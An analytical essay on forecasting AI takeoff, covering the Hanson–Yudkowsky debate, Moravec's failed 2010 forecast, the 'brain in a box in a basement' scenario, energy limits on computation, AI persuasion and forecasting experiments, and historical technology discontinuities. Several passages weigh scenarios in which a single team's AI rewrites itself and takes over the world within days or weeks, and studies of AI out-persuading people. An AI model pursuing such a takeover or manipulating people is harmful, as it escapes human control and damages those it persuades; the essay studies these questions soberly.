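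He warned against extending any trend past a change in its causes. He did not object to extending Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would be doing the work.

That exception matters more than Yudkowsky acknowledges. As long as people do most of the research at an AI laboratory, its progress has much the same causes as earlier research, so by his own rule the record of earlier research should be of some use. The record would stop being useful when AI took over the research, or when someone found a very different way of building AI. A forecaster could then have decent outside data for most of the laboratory's progress but none for the final stage. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about that final stage, and the outside data don't show when it begins.

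### Moravec's forecast for 2010

Yudkowsky's most detailed argument about dates is in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It concerns the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast strong AI for around 2010. The essay is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky invented Moravec's lines, but they lay out the steps of the forecast. Moravec studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations people understood best, and scaled up from it to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He then extrapolated the steady rise in computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010.

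The hardware came in time, but strong AI did not arrive in 2010. The essay dates the hardware to 2008, though Japan's Earth Simulator was already faster than 10 trillion operations a second in 2002.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things, and Moravec had a graph of only one. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t. Let K(t) be what people know by then about how to build a mind, and let R(K) be the computing power they would need with that much knowledge. Strong AI becomes possible in the first year when

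H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

H is easy to measure, but K is much harder because knowledge about minds has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about the function R. Moravec in effect assumed that by 2010 people would know how to build a mind that needed about as much computation as a brain.

The size of the resulting error is simple to work out. If computing power doubles every d years and the true requirement is k times the estimate, the date moves by

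d × log₂ k.

With a doubling time of 18 months, a factor of ten moves the date by 1.5 × 3.32, or about five years.

| Error in the requirement | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 10 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years |

The imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. That is right if computing power doubles about once a year, but if it doubles every 18 months, the shift is ten years.

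Moravec's estimate of the computation needed could be wrong by a factor of a million in either direction. One speaker in the dialogue suggests that a computer might have to simulate the brain down to its chemical signals, which would take far more computation than Moravec allowed, while Yudkowsky himself is sure that a good enough designer could manage with less than the brain uses. Raising the estimate a millionfold would move Moravec's date to 2040. Lowering it by the same factor would move the date to 1980, before he wrote the book, which would mean that the machines had been fast enough for years and nobody knew what to run on them.

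Knowledge also improves, so the requirement R falls while H rises. If research halved R every 18 months as well, a millionfold gap would close in 15 years instead of 30. This helps forecasters only if they know how fast R is falling and how large the gap was initially.

I think Yudkowsky wins this argument against Moravec, or against anyone else who reads a date for strong AI off a graph of hardware.

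Still, this is only one failed forecast, picked by an opponent, and it can't show that no other data would have done better. The table also suggests that the problem shrinks when computing power grows faster. As long as investors fund enough growth to double a laboratory's computing power every six months, even a hundredfold error shifts the forecast by only about three years.

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between two teams. If one team privately finds a way to build a mind with a tenth of the computing power, it gains the equivalent of five years of hardware progress over rivals with the same machines, and outsiders could not see that gain in public graphs of chip progress. A rival with ten times as many machines would cancel the advantage.

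### The basement

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe how he imagined one team getting ahead. In his scenario, a team much like the AI teams of the time adds some deep new insights to what other scientists have published, works in its basement for a while, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo, who in the film invents submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons on an island with a few helpers.

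The scenario depends on AI projects sharing little with one another, which Yudkowsky thought was already the case. He said the leading projects wrote their own code, apart from a few published libraries, and used very little of the knowledge built into other projects' code. He compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. A project that worked alone would lose much less than a country that stopped trading.

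Hanson replied that secrets leak in every industry, as employees change jobs and attend conferences. A company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that it will lose some secrets because it expects to learn others. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, so its overall lead may be small. Yudkowsky pointed out that the National Security Agency does keep its secrets. He said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. He also suggested that the team in the basement would release nothing until it was ready.

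They also disagreed about how many insights were missing. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure it wasn't one or a thousand, and thought it probably wasn't a hundred. With ten equally unpredictable gains instead of a hundred, the 1/√n rule gives a relative spread of 32%. Hanson accepted this part of the logic, saying that when only one idea matters, it's more likely that one team has it and the others don't.

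Hanson himself described a case in which one team might leap ahead. A computer copy of a human brain is useless until it is nearly perfect, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive at that point. He evidently accepted that sudden local jumps are possible, but he objected to the basement scenario because he doubted that programming an AI directly would involve a similar threshold.

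### What AI projects share

Yudkowsky's comparison with species has held up poorly. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Several companies, including Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek has also published papers on how it trained its models. A lab that refused to use anyone else's methods would be at a serious disadvantage, much as Hanson expected.

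This doesn't rule out the basement scenario, because Yudkowsky's team was always going to use published work and only had to keep its own discoveries secret. Open publication helps such a team, since it can start near the frontier for little money and needs to add only the last few insights. The leading companies have also kept secret much of what they have learned about training since about 2020, so outsiders can't count each company's private insights.

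Open models make it harder to keep a long lead based on old discoveries, because rivals can study a good model and build on it. They provide less evidence about a recent discovery that has been kept secret.

A bigger difficulty for the basement scenario is that today's leading models get their ability from enormous amounts of text and computing power. Hanson had argued in 2011 that what a mind contains matters more than any clever design. A few people with a good idea can't buy a large data centre, so anyone who still believes in the scenario has to explain why the team wouldn't need one.

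### A new algorithm on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks large language models (LLMs), like those behind ChatGPT, will never become strong AI, however much their makers improve them. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning algorithm instead, closer to the one in the brain. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered structure. The cortex learns to see, talk, do science and run companies without a separate design for each. Despite decades of research, nobody knows how it works.

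Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could run this algorithm at human level and human speed, and could also train it from scratch. Training would then take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He also guesses that once the new approach did anything impressive, it would need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field). He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He thinks the step would take two years at most, and that a single training run might cover all of it.

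His version is simpler than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself. All the difficulty is in finding the algorithm. Once somebody has it, he can't see what would hold progress back for long, since researchers could add more artificial neurons, run them faster and make copies.

Byrnes concedes that the base rate is against him, since it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to gain huge new abilities from a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are weak comparisons. Nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving suitcases, for example. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize but may have an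 elegant proof.

The cortex is much better evidence than the suitcases. It shows that a very different learning system is possible, and perhaps that people can fail to find it for a long time, but not that a small team would find all of it at once.

Several commenters made roughly this point. One argued that people will build a worse version first, probably on a huge cluster of computers, and may combine it with LLMs. On this view, somebody would use the same ideas and far more hardware to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, even though LLMs took many years of research.

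Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that each helped at least a little, although one of them might still have supplied most of the benefit. A third answered that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed it from cruder engines that did run.

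Byrnes replied that a half-finished version of the new approach would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive until the work was nearly done. This is possible, but it makes his view hard to check, because the absence of any sign of the new approach today is hardly evidence against him.

His claim about LLMs is easier to check. He expects, for example, that an LLM will never write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. The gains OpenAI reports for its coding agents are some evidence against a hard limit, though people still choose the tasks, and running a company is a much larger task than a few hours of research.

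### The 3% estimate

One of these commenters gave a narrowly defined version of the basement scenario about a 3% chance. A small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger and better-resourced group had created powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of government rules. The commenter described 3% as a rough current view and would probably go a little higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

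The 3% estimate excludes a team that took three months or owned a hundred H100s, so it doesn't cover local takeoff in general. The same person put the chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% before extreme superintelligence. Those figures are higher partly because the jump doesn't have to come from a small team, or even from a single team.

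The commenter also thought that events had already provided some evidence against the basement, favouring gradual progress by about 2 to 1. Yudkowsky had expected AI to have little economic effect before the end, whereas people who expected gradual progress could predict the massive investment that followed. Evidence of that strength would lower a 10% probability for the basement to about 5%, and a 90% probability to about 82%. This doesn't settle the argument, but it is one of the few cases where the two views led to different predictions that could be checked.

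### Calling a case unprecedented

The objection to this case is that anyone can claim to be an exception. Kahneman's team could have said that no one had ever written a textbook quite like theirs. Hanson made the same objection in a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, arguing that you can always dismiss an outside view as a surface similarity, yet most inside views turn out no better.

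In 2005 he had proposed an answer, which was to collect past predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented, then count how many came true and how long they took. This would give a base rate even for events described that way. Yudkowsky objected that no such list existed, so whoever made one would have to decide what belonged on it and would probably remember the cases that suited them. He asked why the list shouldn't instead cover all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. The bias he feared is real, but someone with no stake in the answer could reduce it by fixing the rules before collecting the cases. Neither man reported trying to compile such a list.

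Yudkowsky included the objection in his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato accuses a man called Phaecrinon of always finding one more special reason to exempt himself. Phaecrinon asks how engineers can calculate the properties of a bridge unlike any other, and how anything can ever happen for the first time. Plato answers that perhaps things do happen for the first time, but that this doesn't mean we can predict them. The bridge example doesn't carry over to strong AI, because engineers can calculate a bridge's properties from its parts. Plato's answer also counts against Yudkowsky as much as against Hanson, because anyone who says a case is too new for statistics should be modest about his own picture of it too.

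A fair test would be to ask which cause has changed and which past figures depended on it. Yudkowsky can point to the speed of human thought, which Moore's Law depended on. The textbook team could not name such a change, because its members were writing chapters and dealing with a ministry, as earlier teams had.

Hanson came fairly close to this position. In a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he agreed that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said the main question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. In 2013 he called his own evidence from past economic transitions useful but weak. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. But he replied, in his book with Yudkowsky, that many dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times.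 If "many dozens" means sixty, that is one in twenty. This estimate is very rough and describes growth in the whole economy rather than one team's progress, but a sceptic could use it as a starting point.

Yudkowsky's view offers no similar starting point. He admitted in 2008 that he could hardly think of a historical case where extending a trend and his own method, reasoning about changed causes, had given opposite answers, so he had no track record to show that his method was better. Hanson asked him what analysis led him to expect hand-coded AI within a few decades, and to expect it as a single machine that could suddenly take over the world. The request was reasonable, because the argument about dates doesn't imply a single machine.

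### An uncertain date and a short lead

You can be completely ignorant of when strong AI will arrive and still expect several teams to get there together. Suppose N teams work independently, and each is equally likely to succeed at any moment in the next W years. The average gap between the first success and the second is

W / (N + 1).

If teams finished independently and at random over a ten-year period, two teams would finish 3.3 years apart on average. The average gap between the first two finishers would be about 11 months with ten teams and about nine hours with ten thousand. The gap shrinks only because there are more teams, and the date is hard to predict in every case. If all the teams were waiting for the same new chip, the gap could be tiny even with two teams.

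Byrnes expects that once people know the new algorithm and have developed it, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. The cheap hardware he expects would remove one advantage of a leading team. But far fewer groups may be able to find the algorithm, so the first to do so could still have a real lead if it kept quiet. Its lead would depend on how fast it could finish compared with how fast others could copy it. If the last step took two weeks and copying took three months, the first team would finish alone. If the last step took two years, Byrnes's upper figure, its rivals would have 21 months to work on that step too.

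## Forecasting how powerful AI could become

People can argue about how powerful strong AI could become without knowing who will build it or when. Similarly, a chemist can calculate the most energy a litre of petrol can release without predicting which company will make the best engine. Yudkowsky could therefore refuse to predict when strong AI would arrive and still be confident that machines could far outdo the brain.

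In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala asked how much more capable than people AI could become, and how much time and other resources that would take. Most arguments for a high ceiling on AI capability start with hardware.

### Speed and heat

In 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that transistors are a million times faster than neurons, which is easy to check. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while computer chips run at around a billion cycles a second.

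Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this speed is more useful than it looks. A computer that does 1,000 steps one after another can imitate 1,000 slow processors that each do one step. The slow processors often can't imitate the fast computer, because many calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next.

The other argument is about energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least

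E = k T ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which could in principle run its steps backwards, might use less.

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than this limit allows, though in 2008 he had said a million. To reset a stretch of nerve fibre after each signal, the brain has to pump thousands of ions across the fibre's membrane. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient but has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve. General intelligence is much newer, so he thought evolution was unlikely to have come close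 to the best design.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell disputes this figure in *Brain Efficiency*. He thinks the brain probably uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy possible for a conventional computer of its size. He argues that Landauer's formula gives the energy used by a switch that is either right only half the time or infinitely slow. A reliable switch needs up to about 1 electronvolt, while Landauer's minimum at room temperature is 0.018 electronvolts. Wires also use energy, and most of the brain is wiring.

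Cannell also thinks a synapse does much more than flip one bit. He treats it as multiplying numbers with up to about 8 bits of precision, which he estimates takes around 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each. The total is 10,000 electronvolts, or about 560,000 times Landauer's minimum for a single bit, which is almost exactly the factor that Yudkowsky attributed to waste. By Cannell's estimate, most of that energy is needed to calculate accurately with noisy parts.

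One critic replied that a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing sixteen bits at 0.02 electronvolts each, for a total of about 0.32. That is about 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that the critic had again left out reliability and wiring, but he granted that reversible or quantum computers could eventually beat the brain. His limit therefore depends on how people build computers, unlike Landauer's, which holds for any machine that erases bits.

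The brain's energy efficiency affects how much power a million-fold speed advantage would require. If the brain uses half a million times more energy than necessary, better hardware could run the same computation half a million times faster on the same power. If Cannell is right, running a brain-like machine at a billion cycles a second would take about 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts, and a machine the size of a brain would get hotter than the surface of the sun.

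An AI doesn't have to fit inside a skull, however, and a data centre can supply millions of times as much power as a body. So even if the brain is very efficient, machines could still become far more capable than people, though it would be expensive. The brain's efficiency matters to Cannell mainly because of what happens after machines match the brain. If a million-fold improvement were still possible then, it would take about two decades at the usual rate of hardware progress, but an AI improving itself might get there much sooner. If little improvement were possible, there would be little for the AI to speed up. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he lists enormous room for improvement among the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's scenario of one team's AI rewriting itself.

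### An estimate from 2025

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the remaining room for improvement starting from the best current AI instead of from the brain. It measures that room in effective compute, computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
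|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ times |
| Better chips of the current kind | About 200 times |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | About 3 million times (includes the 200) |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | About 300,000 times |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | A further billion times |

The chip figure assumes about 10 bit erasures for each arithmetic operation. Landauer's limit then allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, while chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³. Cannell estimated that the chips of 2021 were only a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limits, close to the factor of 200 that Davidson and colleagues allow for chips of the current kind. The two estimates differ greatly only if engineers can abandon the current way of building chips.

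The software figure is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so matching human learning would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵. They multiplied this by another 10⁴ to 10¹² for better data than people learn from and better algorithms than the brain's. The total runs from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, and 10¹³ is the midpoint of a range whose ends differ by a factor of 100 million. They call the piece a rough research note, and they ignore regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could stop progress long before physical limits do.

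### How much more computation helps

A huge amount of extra computation could still produce little extra ability. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argued that uncertainty limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the first measurement grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, measurements that are k times as precise extend the forecast by only

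d × log₂ k

days. With errors doubling every two days, tenfold precision buys 6.6 more days of forecast, and a million-fold precision buys 40.

Sotala accepted that these limits are real but saw no reason to think people are close to them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slowness of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, and none of them depends on how predictable the world is. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these constraints allow. People also seem able to keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, while a computer could handle thousands.

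He also used evidence from forecasting tournaments. The best entrants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other entrants predicted events 100 days ahead. They worked in their spare time and had little expertise in most of the subjects. Ordinary forecasters were evidently well below the best possible accuracy, though this doesn't show how far below it the superforecasters are.

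On his second question, Sotala found no practical minimum for how long AI would take to become superhuman, and concluded that a takeover within days or weeks was still plausible. He based this on looking for a reason why it must take years and not finding one, which doesn't show that a takeover within weeks is likely.

### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think some outcomes are so random that AI could not predict or control them much better than trained people already do. They call this remaining randomness "irreducible error". They accept that AI will keep improving and that it is already far better than people at chess, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess.

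Forecasting shows what they mean. Suppose an event has probability p, given everything that anyone could know in advance, and a forecaster says q. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Skill can reduce only the second term. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. Trained forecasters can therefore come close to the best possible score and still be off by ten percentage points, which could matter a lot to a decision-maker. The value of p also depends on what counts as knowable. Weather forecasters once relied mostly on guesswork, and much of the error that seemed irreducible disappeared when meteorology improved.

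Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The qualifications matter because most of the evidence from 2026 tests something slightly different.

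*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had picked the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

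The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as a real human limitation but thought it irrelevant to most tasks. In these conversations, speed seems to have accounted for most of the difference.

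The fourth experiment comes closer to their wording, because donating cost participants money. After the conversation, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 7p. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, that people often donate willingly. Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity also isn't much like giving a stranger your savings or your employer's passwords.

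The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The experiments are good evidence that text can change opinions much more than trained people manage to with it, but they barely test whether AI could talk people into harming themselves.

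AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a statistical tie between AI and superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

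*AI is Not Normal Technology* counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. It is too early to say this about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for a tie between AI and people, but a tie could also occur while AI was on its way to overtaking them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the July comparison used human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it also points out that the test leaves out the benefit of working in teams, which Narayanan and Kapoor had specifically mentioned. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies describes the tournament wins as "more like exhibition results".

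Estimates of how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters are partly guesswork. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* offers three, based on past gains from prediction markets, from the best human forecasting team and from computer chess. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate. The author thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people, but even his estimates fall far short of perfect foresight.

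### Atomic energy

In 1903 the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that a radioactive atom gives off at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change in a molecule. Two years later Albert Einstein's formula E = mc² gave the upper limit, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram of matter, or about 21 million tons of TNT. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

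Nobody could tell from this when people would release the energy, or whether they ever could. In a 1933 speech, Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He didn't know which element would do it. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the United States exploded the first nuclear bomb in July 1945.

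E = mc² set a correct ceiling on the energy a bomb could release, but a forecaster most needed to know whether a chain reaction would work. It works only if each split nucleus releases enough neutrons to split more than one other. That number can't be derived from E = mc², so physicists had to discover fission and then measure it. Even the complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases only about a thousandth of the energy given by Einstein's formula, so the bomb came nowhere near the ceiling.

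The formula was equally useless for predicting which country would succeed, since German, British and Soviet physicists all knew it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, because of differences in money, spies, uranium and wartime priorities.

### Superconductors

Ceilings can also be wrong. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. The standard theory, from 1957, explains this by vibrations in the material that bind electrons into pairs. In its simplest form the critical temperature is

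T = 1.13 θ e^(−1/λ),

where θ is a temperature that measures how fast the atoms vibrate and λ is how strongly the vibrations act on the electrons. With plausible values for a metal, 300 kelvin for θ and 0.4 for λ, T is about 28 kelvin. Many physicists took the theory to rule out anything above about 30. The record had stood at 23 since 1973, which made the limit look right.

In 1986 two IBM researchers in Zurich found signs of superconductivity slightly above 30 kelvin in a copper-based ceramic, and in 1987 physicists in the United States found a related material that superconducted above 90 kelvin. The electrons in these ceramics seem to pair up in some other way, so the formula didn't apply to them. The limit later failed for ordinary superconductors too. Magnesium diboride superconducts at 39 kelvin, and in 2015 researchers got hydrogen sulphide to superconduct at 203 kelvin under about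 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. Hydrogen atoms are very light and vibrate fast, which makes θ much larger than in ordinary metals.

The 30-kelvin limit for superconductors was based on known materials, whereas E = mc² follows from basic physics and applies to any material. Landauer's limit also follows from basic physics, at least for machines that erase bits. Cannell's limit assumes conventional wires and switches, and Narayanan and Kapoor's depends on which clues forecasters know how to use. Either could be roughly right, but a new kind of computer could break Cannell's limit and a new source of information could break Narayanan and Kapoor's, much as copper ceramics broke the 30-kelvin limit.

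### Distance, speed and lead

Suppose software can improve by a factor of 10¹³. It would reach that ceiling in 13 years if it improved tenfold every year, in 27 years at threefold a year, and in 13 months at tenfold a month. A forecaster therefore needs other evidence to estimate the speed of progress. Moravec's failed forecast showed that knowing the size of the possible improvement isn't enough to work out how to achieve it either.

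A ceiling can't pick out the leading team, because every team has the same one. It can restrict how far ahead that team gets. If K is the ceiling and C₂ is the ability of the second-best team, the leader's advantage can't be greater than

K − C₂.

A laboratory can gain a large lead on a task only if the limit on AI performance at that task is high, and a high limit doesn't make such a lead likely. For example, if AI forecasters level off just above the best people and several laboratories reach that level, none of them can gain much of an advantage from predicting elections, though one could still be years ahead in designing chips.

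## How often technology breakthroughs jumped ahead of the trend

Hanson's side argued that many small gains average out, but that argument can't establish how often very large gains occur. AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson in 2019, looked for such gains in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of where it had been heading. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps.

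*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that these jumps, or discontinuities, were more common than the lead researcher had expected, though still not very common. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a familiar argument against local takeoff, which holds that sudden jumps are very rare and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The historical data test the first claim much better than the second.

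### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' researchers found trends by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good ones, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises, so the trends aren't a random sample. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says this produced around ninety suggestions, and the team never examined or never finished examining about fifty of them. For the rest, they looked for something they could measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin.

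They then worked out how many years early each new data point was. Suppose the last point was x₁ in year t₁, the new one is x₂ in year t₂, and the trend had been rising by r a year. The size of the jump is

D = (x₂ − x₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁).

For example, if a trend stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five of those years actually passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the trend is exponential, the same formula works with the logarithms of x₁ and x₂.

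The team counted only jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend. Of the 88 jumps they found, 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can move several trends at once. Columbus's second voyage was a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but it isn't among the ten because there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

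The answer depends heavily on which curve the trend is assumed to follow. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The researchers had no long record of the world's largest ships, so they compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships. These had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year (the tons here measure cargo capacity). At that rate, reaching the Great Eastern's 22,990 tons would have taken about 419 years. Only three years had passed since 1855, so the ship was about 416 years early. A straight line between the same two warships rises by less than 11 tons a year, which would make the Great Eastern nearly 1,800 years early.

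Neither curve fits the warships very well, because their growth kept accelerating. A hyperbola fits better:

size = a / (T − t),

where a is a constant and T is a date at which the size becomes infinite, in this case the late 1860s. On this curve, any size at all is due before T, so a ship that appears a decade or so before T can't be much more than a decade early. The Great Eastern comes out 11 or 13 years early, depending on how you measure its size. All eleven of the jumps in the tonnage of the navy's own ships disappear too. But the hyperbola was a terrible forecast. Nobody built an infinitely large ship around 1870, and Grace notes that by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build one larger than the Great Eastern.

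The choice of measure matters about as much as the choice of curve. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one then standing. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead for a message of 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per kilogram of explosive, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar.

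Measuring jumps in years of progress is also awkward for a fast-moving field. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, so a fairly modest improvement would have counted as a century of progress. With computing power doubling every 18 months, a hundred-year jump would mean a roughly 10²⁰-fold improvement. A laboratory could get dangerously far ahead of its rivals without coming near the threshold for a large jump.

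### Three base rates from the same data

AI Impacts gives three rates for large, robust jumps, and they look so different that it is easy to pick the one you like.

The average trend had 0.001 of these jumps a year, which makes the chance of at least one in ten years 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. This is the rate to use for estimating whether a particular trend will jump in the next decade. When the researchers instead pooled all the years of all the trends, they got a lower rate, about 0.0002 a year, because some trends begin with thousands of years of poor data.

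Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. This is the probability to use for a new result when you don't yet know how good it is.

Finally, 14% of all the progress in an average trend came from these jumps. On these figures, there is about a 14% chance that a trend will pass a level chosen in advance, such as a particular height, speed or temperature, in a large jump. If strong AI is a particular level on some scale of ability, this is the most relevant of the three figures to whether it will arrive suddenly.

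A single trend can have all three rates. Suppose a trend lasts 1,000 years and has 71 new records, of which 70 are ordinary steps and one is a jump 11.4 times as large as an ordinary step. One jump in 1,000 years is a rate of 0.1% per year, and one jump in 71 records is 1.4% of records. The jump makes up 14% of the total progress (11.4 of 81.4 steps' worth).

The per-record and yearly rates no longer agree when records are set much more often than in the historical trends, as they are in AI. If AI developers set five records a year on a test, they will set fifty in a decade. At 1.4% per record, the chance of at least one large jump in that decade is 51%, compared with 1% using the yearly rate. Neither figure is credible for AI. A forecaster has to decide whether the number of jumps grows with time or with attempts, which can't be determined from the averages.

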